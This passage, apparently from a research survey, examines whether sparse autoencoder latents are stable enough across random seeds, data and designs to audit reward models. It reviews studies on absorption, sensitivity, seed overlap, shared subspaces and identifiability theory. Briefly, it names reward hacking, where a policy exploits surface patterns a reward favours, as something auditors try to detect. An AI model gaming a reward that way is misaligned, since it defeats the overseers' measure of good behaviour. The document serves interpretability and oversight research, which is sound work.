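The method also keeps too little constant for a reward audit. Each new SAE keeps the encoder directions but relearns the decoder directions and firing thresholds. A latent weight, $w^{\top}d_i$, can therefore change because it depends on the decoder direction $d_i$. Because the selection uses next-token prediction, it could discard a latent that strongly affects the reward. An auditor could instead score latents by their effect on the reward, but nobody has shown that this would leave an equally stable set.

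A more recent proposal, *C$^{2}$R* (2026), adds a training penalty for inconsistency between samples. In an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, the rare letters Q, J and X had absorption rates below 0.1, no higher than those of common letters such as C and S, even though the penalty is weaker for features that appear rarely. This is encouraging for rare concepts in a reward, but letters are much simpler than most things a reward might depend on.

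### Latents that miss paraphrases of their own triggers

The first-letter test requires a concept that researchers can define in advance. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) developed a test that works for any latent that fires often enough. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activated a latent and asked it to write ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it. The prompt included no label, so a badly worded label can't cause a low score.

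They sampled 10,000 latents from a Gemma Scope SAE that has about a million. They dropped those that fired too rarely or that no longer fired when the passages were shortened, which left 2,061. Most of these had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) fired on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 fired on no more than a fifth. So a latent can have a good label and still often fail to fire where that label applies. The share of unreliable latents in the whole SAE could be higher or lower, because the test excluded nearly four-fifths of the sample, including all the latents that rarely fire.

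To check whether the generated passages resembled the originals, people compared them without knowing where each passage came from. They rated 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real triggers, and gave the same rating to 83% of the real triggers.

This makes bad paraphrases an unlikely explanation, but it leaves open whether the failure comes from the SAE or the network. With absorption, the probe shows that the network represents the letter even though the latent doesn't fire. Sensitivity has no such check, and a network might treat two passages differently even though people can't tell them apart. In a reward network, the score can help separate these cases. If two hedged answers get the same score and the "hedging" latent fires on only one, other latents or the reconstruction error must make up the difference in the sum. If the scores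 differ by about as much as the latent's contribution, the latent may be tracking a distinction that the network makes.

Sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew. It averaged 0.92 to 0.94 in Gemma Scope SAEs with about 65,000 latents, and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. At any given size, sensitivity was higher when more latents could be active. Tian and colleagues found the same decline with size in all seven SAE designs they compared using smaller dictionaries, including Matryoshka SAEs.

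## What changes between random seeds

Training an SAE starts from random weights, which are generated from a number called the seed. Changing only the seed can change the latents the SAE learns. Latents also change when a dictionary grows, but the extra room for detail explains that change. When two dictionaries differ only in their seed, there is no reason to prefer either as a description of the network.

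### Matching latents across runs

The latents of an SAE have no natural order. Shuffling them, along with their encoder and decoder directions, gives an SAE that computes the same function, so latent 300 in one run has no particular relation to latent 300 in another. Researchers have to pair the latents before comparing them, usually by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, written $s_{ij}$ for latent $i$ in one run and latent $j$ in the other.

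The simplest rule pairs each latent with the most similar one in the other dictionary, even if several latents end up with the same partner. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the one-to-one assignment with the highest total similarity, but EleutherAI reported that this took eight hours and over 300 gigabytes of memory for dictionaries of 131,000 latents. The simpler rule is usually good enough. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tried both in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* and matched almost the same set of latents each way.

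Most studies count a pair as a match if its similarity is at least 0.7, which is far above chance. Among 16,384 random directions in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small, the one closest to a given direction has a similarity of only about 0.14. But an average similarity should be compared with this kind of random baseline, not zero. In *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility*, the reconstruction of SAEs with little training seemed to have converged, but their decoder similarity was within 1.5% of the value for random dictionaries.

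Comparing only decoder directions can also be misleading, because absorption changes when a latent fires but leaves its decoder direction intact. A stricter test requires the encoder directions to match too. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the number of latents that pass this stricter test, along with two looser measures, the average best similarity and the share of latents whose best similarity exceeds 0.7. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) separately tests whether removing matched latents changes the output in the same way.

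For a fitted reward, 0.7 is a loose standard. If two directions of length one have similarity $s$, then $d'=s\,d+\sqrt{1-s^2}\,u$ for some direction $u$ perpendicular to $d$, and the latent weight in the second run is

$$w^{\top}d'=s\,(w^{\top}d)+\sqrt{1-s^2}\,(w^{\top}u)$$

If the reward head has length one and points along $u$, the latent has a weight of 0 in one run and 0.71 in the other, although the pair counts as a match. At a similarity of 0.95, the second weight would still be 0.31.

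### How much two dictionaries share

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) applied the strict test to TopK SAEs trained on the same data in the same order, but with different starting weights. Two dictionaries of 32,768 latents for one layer of Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents. Dictionaries of 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. The similarities formed a high cluster and a low one, so most latents either closely matched a latent in the other dictionary or had no similar latent there.

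Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine seeds for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents had good labels, so a convincing label doesn't guarantee that a second run would produce the same latent. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 for predicting where it fired. The best match the algorithm found for it in the other run had a similarity of 0.10 and seemed to fire on single characters inside longer words.

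Overlap fell as the dictionary grew and as more latents could be active at once, and it rose with longer training. To explain the differences between seeds, Paulo and Belrose point to the training objective, which has many local optima where training can stop. They infer that absorption is not the main cause, since allowing more active latents reduces absorption but also reduced overlap.

The overlap between seeds also depends on the SAE's design. On GPT-2, ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs did, which fits the 94% of latents that Leask and colleagues matched between equal-sized dictionaries. Comparisons of published SAEs can miss seed effects entirely. Google DeepMind's researchers told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so agreement between Gemma Scope dictionaries is weak evidence about what features a new seed would produce.

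Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, give a more hopeful figure of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M. Their measure is the average similarity under the best one-to-one pairing $\pi$ of the $M$ latents:

$$\frac{1}{M}\,\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left|s_{i\,\pi(i)}\right|$$

The value of 0.80 is an average similarity, not the share of latents that the runs have in common. If 60% of the pairs had a similarity of 0.97 and the rest 0.55, the average would be 0.80, but only 60% would pass the 0.7 threshold. In the experiment, about 83% of pairs had a similarity above 0.58, so at most about 83% passed the 0.7 threshold.

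Song and colleagues' set-up was also more favorable to consistency. Their SAEs had 16,384 latents, half as many as Paulo and Belrose used for Pythia and an eighth as many as for Llama. Song and colleagues compared only decoder directions, and chose each SAE's settings to give the highest consistency. The two results are compatible, because a small, carefully tuned dictionary for a small network can be fairly reproducible even though a large dictionary for a larger network may share under a third of its latents with one trained from a different seed.

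Studies conflict on which SAE design is most consistent between seeds. Song and colleagues found that TopK SAEs were the most consistent, and that ReLU SAEs were less consistent because their dictionaries had many rarely active latents that matched poorly. The studies used different networks, training recipes and scores, so an auditor can't assume that either ranking holds for a reward network.

Rare latents were generally less reproducible. The 127 rarest latents in the TopK dictionary, which fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens, had an average similarity of 0.51 with their partners, compared with 0.96 for the 33 most frequent. A simulation suggests that this is because SAEs have too few latents for the rare features, so each run can represent a different subset of them. When some groups of features were more common than others, the number of latents for each group was proportional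 to the group's frequency raised to a power of about 1.34, so a group ten times as common would get about 22 times as many latents.

Too many latents can also make two dictionaries disagree, even when both contain good versions of the true features. In another simulation, SAEs with 160 latents were trained on data with 80 true features. The latents that best matched the true features had an average similarity of 0.95 with them, but the average similarity between two runs was only 0.77. Because there were more latents than features, several latents could represent the same feature, and different runs learned different ones.

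Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary usefully divides up activation space but is not a universal list of the network's features. *Position* (2025), an earlier version of Song and colleagues' paper, replies that even a useful decomposition is more valuable to science if its parts are stable. That is true, but a stable latent can still be an artifact. If merging "blue" and "square" lowers the training loss, it does so for every seed, so a "blue square" latent could appear in every run.

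### Ninety-six dictionaries of one layer

Comparing two runs shows how many latents have a counterpart, but not which ones would reappear most of the time. To find out, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 latents, 64 of them active at a time, and only the initialization differed. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a similar one:

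$$\hat p_i=\frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\max_j \cos\!\left(d_i,d^{(k)}_j\right)\ge 0.7\right]$$

On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of runs. About 52% of latents were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of runs), 10% were unstable (reappearing in at most 5%), and the other 38% fell in between. If an auditor's report named ten latents, each with an independent 75% chance of reappearing, a new seed would reproduce all ten only about 6% of the time.

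More training didn't remove the unstable latents. Their share fell early on and then leveled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. The choice of SAE made a bigger difference, as these results for dictionaries of the same size show:

| SAE design | Active latents | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
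| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

(HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity.) The ReLU SAE had almost no unstable latents, but it left 16.7% of the variance unexplained, compared with 10.8% for a TopK SAE of similar sparsity. An auditor who chose it for its stability would therefore leave more of the activation unexplained. JumpReLU offers a better tradeoff. With 93 active latents, it explained as much variance as the TopK SAE with 80, and it had a third as many unstable latents.

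Results from other layers and networks make it hard to predict how stable a reward network's dictionary would be. In GPT-2, 22% of latents were unstable at layer 4 and only 3% at layer 10, but Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in the last layer, where auditors often read rewards, than in the middle ones. Dictionary size had no consistent effect either. Going from 16,384 to 65,536 latents cut the unstable share to 9% at GPT-2's layer 4 but raised it from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

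### What the unstable latents do

Unstable latents tended to respond to the spelling of words. Typical explanations described the substring "wr" or "Tro" at the start of a word. Explanations for stable latents were more often about phrases and grammatical roles, such as "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the explanations for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones. GPT-5 could tell the two kinds apart 88% of the time from the explanations alone.

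Gerasimov and colleagues switched off random samples of stable and unstable latents in separate tests to measure how much each kind mattered. Unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the team switched off four times as many unstable latents, which more than made up for the difference in frequency. Removing the unstable latents barely changed the explained variance, while removing the stable ones reduced it substantially. When the reduced reconstruction replaced the real activation inside GPT-2, the network's next-token predictions also got much worse without the stable latents and only slightly worse without the unstable ones.

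This suggests building a dictionary from the latents that recur across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several runs, removed near-duplicates, and selected the 16,384 with the highest reappearance rates. After brief further training on about 2 million tokens, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and contained far fewer unstable latents. Its average automated interpretability score rose from 0.82 to 0.85, although it did slightly worse on two tests of targeted edits. A dictionary built from the rarest latents in the pool did worse than an SAE given the same brief training from random weights.

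Pooling is the most practical remedy so far, and an auditor could apply it to a reward network by training several SAEs. But some of the selected latents drifted toward directions with lower reappearance rates during the further training, so pooling doesn't eliminate the instability. Unstable directions apparently help optimize the training objective.

In a control experiment, the same training procedure applied to a GPT-2 with random weights produced latents whose explanations could still score highly, but few of these latents reappeared with a new seed. The reappearance rates therefore revealed that the latents came from an untrained network, which the explanations alone would not have done.

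### Matching function without matching latents

An auditor who checks that two dictionaries do the same job still needs to match their features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues showed this in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026). They varied the amount of training data, not the seed, comparing SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million.

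For Qwen3-8B, SAEs using BatchTopK (a version of TopK that sets the limit across a batch of inputs) needed only 5 million tokens to preserve 98% to 99% of the network's predictive performance. The reference did better by about half a percentage point. Yet only 1.1% of latents passed the strict test for being the same in both dictionaries. Gemma 2 2B gave a similar picture:

| SAE for Gemma 2 2B | Training tokens | Encoder and decoder pick the same partner | Both similarities at least 0.7 |
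|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |

The third column shows that most latents in the small-data dictionaries had a recognizable partner in the reference, but the two often had quite different directions and labels. In one pair with a similarity of around 0.5, the first latent's explanation was about medical topics, particularly cancer, and the second's was about mathematical expressions and code.

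These percentages may even be too high. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the latent has the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the two SAEs had started from the same weights. Different seeds would probably have reduced the overlap. More data increased it, but their proof that the dictionaries eventually converge assumes that the best dictionary is unique.

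Two fitted rewards that rank responses equally well may therefore still put their weight on different latents.

### Shared subspaces

When a latent doesn't reappear, the new dictionary may have lost the information, or it may represent the same information with different directions. Any two non-parallel directions in a plane can describe every point in it, so an SAE that only has to cover the plane might learn a different pair with every seed.

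Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The unstable latents of one run occupied roughly 450 to 500 of the 768 available dimensions, while an equal number of stable latents occupied about 620. The main directions among one run's unstable latents also described the unstable latents in other runs well. A classifier trained to identify unstable latents from their decoder directions in one run worked nearly as well on another.

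They then created synthetic data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty had directions of their own, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. Each input was the sum of eight features. TopK SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost every time, while the latents for the 20 had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25. Even so, the subspaces those latents spanned were more similar across runs than expected by chance.

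In the model, crowding features into a plane is enough to cause instability. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that unstable latents in a real network may not all arise this way. The model also confines the crowded features to two dimensions, whereas the unstable latents in GPT-2 spread over more than half of all dimensions. A random 450-dimensional subspace would contain 59% of the squared length of an average vector, so some agreement between runs is expected by chance.

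In the synthetic case, the individual features were still partly recoverable. For inputs with only one unstable latent active, the researchers subtracted the stable latents' contributions from the activation and clustered the remainders. The cluster centers were closer to the true features than the SAE's own directions were. But the method required knowing how many features to look for, and retraining an SAE around the corrected directions didn't improve its reconstruction.

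### Curved concepts

A group of latents may also change with the seed because the concept it covers varies continuously. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied concepts that a network seems to arrange along a manifold, such as a curve or surface. Besides the circle of weekdays, they found manifolds for temperature, color and age in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. Moving an activation along a manifold, say from Wednesday to Thursday, smoothly changed the network's word probabilities, so the network uses the manifold and doesn't merely contain it.

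An SAE can represent a curve, such as the weekday circle, with a few latents that are active together, or it can give each latent its own section of the curve. Bhalla and colleagues trained five designs of SAE on Llama and found a mixture of the two, which they call dilution. Many overlapping latents together represented each shape, and describing a shape well took far more latents than it had dimensions. For calendar years, some latents fired on a particular final digit, and so on every tenth year, while others carried information about the decade.

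A curve has no natural dividing points, so autoencoders trained from different seeds can divide it into different stretches and reconstruct it equally well. Bhalla and colleagues suggest this is one reason for the instability that others had measured. On this view, the runs recover the same curve and differ only in the boundaries of each latent's stretch.

The usual matching test can miss such a disagreement. For example, four latents might cover a circle by pointing at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees in one run, and at 45, 135, 225 and 315 degrees in another. Every latent has a partner in the other run with a similarity of 0.707, so they all pass. If the reward head has a slope of 1 toward 0 degrees, the latents' reward weights are 1, 0, −1 and 0 in the first run and 0.71, −0.71, −0.71 and 0.71 in the second. An auditor would report two latents that don't affect the reward when using the first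 dictionary, but none when using the second.

Comparing decoder directions is a poor way to find the latents that belong to one shape, because latents for neighboring stretches of it can point in quite different directions. Grouping latents by which ones fire together and which exclude each other, after adjusting for how often each one fires, worked better. This method recovered the groups for temperature and color without labels. It also found a range that nobody had looked for, the degree of uncertainty and measurement error in scientific writing. The groups were not fully reliable because some latents respond to several things at once.

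In the hedging example, if the reward network also represents uncertainty as a range, one seed might produce latents for slight and extreme hedging, while another might produce a single latent for moderate hedging. The auditor would do better to plot the score against the degree of hedging than to check whether the "hedging" latent has a positive weight.

### A reward within a shared subspace

Suppose two runs do find the same subspace but choose different directions in it. Put the decoder directions that span the subspace into the columns of a matrix $D$, with no redundant columns. The part of the reward head that lies in the subspace is

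$$w_S=D\,(D^{\top}D)^{-1}D^{\top}w$$

If a second run spans the same subspace with different directions, its matrix is $D'=DA$ for some invertible $A$. Substituting $D'$ for $D$ in the expression for $w_S$ makes every $A$ cancel, so $w_S$ stays the same, but the latent weights change from $D^{\top}w$ to $A^{\top}D^{\top}w$.

For example, let hedging and apology be perpendicular directions $u_1$ and $u_2$ of length one, and let the reward head give 2 points per unit of hedging and nothing for apology. One run learns a latent for each, with weights of 2 and 0. Another learns the directions $(u_1+u_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(u_1-u_2)/\sqrt2$, which an auditor might label "apologetic hedging" and "blunt hedging". Both have a weight of 1.41. For an activation of $3u_1+u_2$, the first dictionary gives

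$$3\times2+1\times0=6$$

and the second gives

$$2.83\times1.41+1.41\times1.41\approx6$$

The first auditor might report that apologies are irrelevant, and the second that the network rewards apologetic hedging. Their named latents depend on the dictionary, but in this example both would find the same projection, $w_S = 2u_1$. Both could correctly say that adding a unit of hedging raises the score by 2 and that adding an apology doesn't change it.

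In practice the subspaces will match only roughly. If the largest angle between them is $\theta$, the two estimates of the subspace's contribution to a score can differ by at most $\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert\sin\theta$. For an angle of 10 degrees, that is 17% of the largest score the reward head could give an activation of that length. The formula assumes that each SAE fully reconstructs the part of the activation inside its subspace.

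The projection is easier to interpret when the subspace is small. In the weekday plane, it is an arrow toward the favored day. For all the unstable latents in GPT-2, it would be a vector in hundreds of dimensions, which might be reproducible but would be as hard to read as the reward head itself. An auditor who wants a description in words needs small groups of latents, each with an identifiable subject, like those Bhalla and colleagues tried to find.

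### Whether unstable latents matter to a reward

One could reply that none of this is urgent, since unstable latents had little effect in the masking experiment. If they mostly track word fragments and hardly affect predictions, an auditor could describe the reward using only the stable ones.

The experiment measured averages over ordinary text, but how a reward scores rare inputs can also matter. Suppose a latent lowers the score by 5 points on the one response in 1,000 that contains instructions for a weapon, and the other latents give scores a variance of 1. Removing the latent changes the average score by 0.005, and the latent accounts for about 2.4% of the variance. The latent looks negligible by either measure, but it may be all that makes the network reject those responses. Rare latents also reproduce worst across seeds. Song and colleagues warn that judging features by their consistency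 could lead researchers to overlook rare but important ones, such as those for minority groups or infrequent behavior.

Training a language model on a reward can also make rare text common, because the model learns to produce whatever scores well, including text that hardly appeared in the SAE's training data. If an unstable latent gives a high score to an odd phrase, the model may learn to use the phrase constantly.

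A latent that responds to spelling can still be relevant to a reward. Boxed answers separated high-reward from low-reward transcripts in the study by Nagilla and colleagues, and a stock closing line activated SARM's "ethical considerations" latent. Flaws in a reward often involve surface patterns like these.

Another reason not to infer a latent's effect on reward from its effect on reconstruction is that an SAE's training objective gives the most weight to directions in which activations vary a lot, while a reward head can read from any direction. Gerasimov and colleagues tried an objective that gives more weight to directions with little variation. It could reduce the number of unstable latents, but explained variance fell substantially. The ordinary objective may therefore leave some directions poorly determined because they matter little to reconstruction, however much they matter to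 the reward.

The reply may still be right for a particular reward network. None of these seed comparisons used a reward model, and masking the unstable latents of a reward model's SAE would test the reply directly. The auditor would need to check which individual responses change rank, especially among rare and harmful requests, because changes in these disputed cases might not show up in the average score.

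## When a sparse dictionary is unique in theory

SAEs trained from different seeds often disagree, but sparse dictionaries are sometimes more stable. Researchers who trained dictionaries on small patches of natural photographs kept finding similar striped edge detectors, even with different algorithms and photographs. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, take this as a hint that such features "may, in some sense, be canonical". They and other mathematicians have proved that data can determine a dictionary under certain conditions. A reward network's activations would have to meet conditions like these before theory could guarantee an auditor a unique list of latents.

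### Codes for a known dictionary

In the simplest case, the dictionary is fixed and only the latent activations are unknown. Put the decoder directions into the columns of a matrix $D$, and let $z$ be a code, meaning a list of latent activations, with at most $k$ nonzero entries. Many codes can give the same activation, but perhaps only one of them is sparse. Candes and Tao (2004), in *Decoding by Linear Programming*, showed that a sparse code is unique if some $\delta$ below 1 satisfies

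$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2\le\lVert Dz\rVert^2\le(1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2$$

for every $z$ with at most $2k$ nonzero entries. This condition, restricted isometry, means that any $2k$ of the directions behave somewhat like perpendicular ones, for which $\delta$ would be 0.

To prove this, suppose two codes $z$ and $z'$, each with at most $k$ nonzero entries, give the same activation. Then $D(z-z')=0$. Since $z-z'$ has at most $2k$ nonzero entries, the left-hand inequality gives $(1-\delta)\lVert z-z'\rVert^2\le0$, so the codes are identical.

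When $\delta$ is close to 1, a small reconstruction error is enough to undo this uniqueness. For a pair of directions, $\delta$ is the absolute value of their cosine similarity, so two directions 10 degrees apart have a $\delta$ of 0.985. Suppose both have length one, and an activation of length one lies halfway between them. If only one latent may fire, either latent reconstructs the activation with an error of 0.087, so the two codes are equally sparse and equally accurate. An activation exactly along one of the directions would have only one exact code, but SAEs rarely reconstruct anything exactly.

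Suppose the reward head has length 10 and is perpendicular to this activation, in the same plane. Apart from a constant, the network's score is 0. Depending on which latent fires, it would contribute +0.87 or −0.87, and the reconstruction error would cancel that contribution. Whether the network seems to reward or penalize the response therefore depends on which of two nearly parallel latents fires.

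Even a unique sparse code can be hard to find, because checking every combination of directions takes exponentially long. Candes and Tao's main result is that minimizing the L1 norm finds the right code under a somewhat stricter condition. An SAE's one-step encoder is a faster approximation, so it can miss the correct code even when the dictionary determines it.

### Recovering an unknown dictionary

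An SAE must also learn the dictionary. Data can never determine the order or scale of the latents, but Hillar and Sommer (2011) proved in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* that enough varied samples determine everything else about the dictionary and the codes, provided that no two different codes with at most $k$ active latents give the same activation in the true dictionary. Under these conditions, any dictionary that has the same number of latents and fits the data perfectly with at most $k$ active per input is the true dictionary, reordered and rescaled.

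In the simplest case, $k=1$, each activation lies along one true direction, so a competing dictionary must reconstruct it with a single latent along the same line. If there are as many latents as lines, each line has exactly one latent.

The earlier example of colored shapes, with three colors and three shapes, illustrates the case $k=2$. In that example every active latent had the value 1, so all blue squares had the same activation, and a single "blue square" latent could reconstruct them. If the strengths of the color and the shape vary independently, blue squares spread over part of a plane, which takes two latents to cover. Six latents must then cover nine planes, so the planes have to share directions. The blue-square plane and the blue-circle plane meet only along the direction for blue, so the dictionary needs a latent there. Variation in strength therefore rules out the dictionary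 of nine combinations that fitted the simpler data.

The number of samples that guarantees uniqueness grows very quickly with the number of latents and how many are active. One of Hillar and Sommer's results uses $k+1$ random samples for every possible set of $k$ latents. That is 45 samples for six latents with two active, but about $10^{182}$ for 16,384 latents with 64 active. The longest SAE training runs in the seed experiments used about $10^{10}$ tokens. Fewer samples might well be enough, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

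Garfinkle and Hillar extended the theorem to noisy data. If the reconstruction error is small enough, the recovered directions are off by at most a constant multiple of that error. Their version also doesn't require every combination of features to occur. For the colored shapes, 16 suitably varied samples of each of the nine combinations, 144 in all, are enough to determine the six directions.

They also considered dictionaries with too many latents. With seven latents for the colored shapes, and somewhat more data, the theorem guarantees that the dictionary contains at least four of the six true directions. With eight latents it guarantees two, and with nine, the number of color-shape combinations, it guarantees none. The dictionary could contain more true directions than the theorem guarantees, because Garfinkle and Hillar proved that their conditions are sufficient, not that they are necessary.

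One of these conditions, especially relevant to rewards, is that the combinations that include a given feature must have no other feature in common. Blue meets this condition because it occurs with squares, circles and triangles. The feature that distinguishes medical hedging from other hedging fails it, because it always occurs with hedging. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the kind of hierarchy that leads to absorption.

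The conditions hold with probability one if the dictionary and the codes' values are random draws from continuous distributions and there are enough samples of the right combinations. But a trained network's features aren't random draws, and there is no known efficient way to check the conditions for a large dictionary.

### One dictionary with two explanations

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, brought this theory to SAEs. They call an SAE nearly identifiable if two independent training runs on unlimited data would satisfy

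$$\lVert D-D'\Pi^{\top}\rVert\le\epsilon_D\qquad\text{and}\qquad\lVert f(h)-\Pi f'(h)\rVert_2\le\epsilon_z$$

where $D$ and $D'$ are the two dictionaries, $f$ and $f'$ are the encoders, and $\Pi$ reorders the latents and may flip their signs. The definition is informative only if both bounds are small, since any two SAEs satisfy it with large enough ones. Researchers can estimate the bounds by retraining, without knowing the network's true features.

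The definition has separate bounds for the dictionary and the codes because stability in one doesn't guarantee stability in the other. Nelson and colleagues prove this with an impossibility theorem. They construct a dictionary for which any accurate encoder that uses at most $k$ latents has an equally accurate alternative that also uses at most $k$ but activates different latents on some inputs.

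Their construction with $k=2$ has a simple interpretation for a reward. Take the earlier example in which the reward head gives 2 points per unit of hedging and none for apology. The dictionary has latents for both, plus two latents for mixtures of them. One response contains one unit of each:

| Latent | Direction | Latent weight | Contribution with encoder A | Contribution with encoder B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
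| Hedging | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Apology | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hedging with some apology | (0.89, 0.45) | 1.79 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Apology with some hedging | (0.45, 0.89) | 0.89 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Total | | | 2 | 2 |

Encoder A activates the first two latents at 1 each, and encoder B activates the mixtures at 0.75 each. Both use two latents and reconstruct the activation perfectly. The latent weights $w^{\top}d_i$ are the same for both encoders, because they depend only on the reward head and the dictionary. But an auditor using encoder A would attribute the whole score to hedging, while one using encoder B would attribute a third of it to a latent that mostly represents apology.

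An auditor could therefore reproduce the list of weights exactly but not the explanation of why a particular response scored well. Beigi and colleagues' method for detecting reward hacking depends on each latent's contribution to individual responses, so it could flag different latents from the same dictionary if the encoder changed.

The theorem only shows that such dictionaries exist. In the construction, every direction lies in the same $k$-dimensional subspace, which wouldn't be true of a useful dictionary for a language model. The alternative encoder may also need negative activations, which ordinary SAEs don't allow. Without them, encoder B's explanation works only for activations that lie between the two mixed directions. An L1 penalty would favor encoder B, whose activations sum to 1.49 instead of 2, but a TopK rule would favor neither encoder. Experiments are needed to show how often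 trained SAEs have this problem.

### An SAE designed to be identifiable

Nelson and colleagues identify three properties of ordinary SAEs that hinder uniqueness, and they change the design to address each one.

Because ordinary latents can't have negative activations, an SAE often learns two latents that point in opposite directions, such as one for hedging and one for confidence. Opposite directions violate restricted isometry as badly as parallel ones do. Nelson and colleagues use AbsTopK, an existing rule that keeps the $k$ activations with the largest absolute values and allows them to be negative. A retrained SAE may then reverse a latent's direction, but the activation also changes sign, so the latent's contribution to the reward stays the same.

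Another problem is that nothing in ordinary training makes the dictionary satisfy restricted isometry, and checking every group of $2k$ latents would be impractical. Nelson and colleagues require it only for groups that occur in the data, specifically the latents active on either of two inputs. For such a group $S$, they measure how far the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $G_S=D_S^{\top}D_S$ are from 1:

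$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}(\lambda_i-1)^2=\frac{\operatorname{tr}(G_S^2)}{|S|}-1$$

For a pair of latents, this quantity is the square of their cosine similarity. The identifiable SAE (iSAE) combines AbsTopK with a training penalty on an estimate of this quantity.

Finally, an encoder with a single matrix and a threshold may be too simple to find the right code. A variant called iSAE-ME uses a five-step encoder, in which each step refines the code from the previous one.

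Nelson and colleagues prove that SAEs that meet the approximate isometry condition are nearly identifiable if their reconstruction error is low enough and their codes are varied enough. The differences between runs then shrink to zero as the error does. While formalizing the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, they found that their original assumption about variety was too weak and replaced it with a stronger one. The versions of the theorems they checked leave out the probabilities but keep the main parts of the argument.

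The condition on reconstruction error is very strict. The error on every input must satisfy

$$\epsilon\le\frac{\zeta\,(1-\delta)\,\alpha}{8\sqrt{k}\,(\alpha+2)},\qquad\alpha=\sqrt{1-\left(\frac{2\delta}{1+\delta}\right)^2}$$

where $\zeta$ measures the variety of the codes. In the best case, $\delta=0$ and the bound is $\zeta/(24\sqrt{k})$. For activations of length one, $\zeta$ can't be much more than 1, so with 40 active latents the error can be at most about 0.7% of the activation's length. Nelson and colleagues' most accurate SAE for Pythia-160M had an average squared error of 0.148, which corresponds to a typical error of about 38%. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to these SAEs, although SAEs that miss its conditions may still turn out to be consistent.

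On synthetic data made from 4,096 random directions, the average similarity of matched directions between runs rose from 0.61 for TopK to 0.999 for iSAE-ME. The overlap between codes, meaning the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either, rose from 0.11 to 0.997. The typical error was about 3%, several times what the theorem allows.

The results were mixed for the activations of Pythia-160M and of DINOv2, a vision model. All the SAEs had 4,096 latents, with 40 active:

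| Network and SAE | Squared error | Similarity of directions | Overlap of active latents | Difference between codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.492 |
| Pythia, AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.212 |
| Pythia, iSAE | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.256 |
| Pythia, iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.297 |
| DINOv2, TopK | 0.217 | 0.836 | 0.519 | 0.442 |
| DINOv2, AbsTopK | 0.235 | 0.862 | 0.524 | 0.424 |
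| DINOv2, iSAE | 0.237 | 0.846 | 0.585 | 0.372 |
| DINOv2, iSAE-ME | 0.191 | 0.807 | 0.356 | 0.451 |

The last column is the distance between matched codes, relative to their average length. For Pythia, an overlap of 0.398 means two TopK runs shared about 23 of the 40 latents active on a typical input. AbsTopK raised that number to about 31, so most of the improvement came from allowing negative activations. The isometry penalty then lowered the overlap for Pythia but raised it for DINOv2. The five-step encoder reduced the reconstruction error but made the directions and the sets of active latents less consistent, which Nelson and colleagues attribute to training difficulties.

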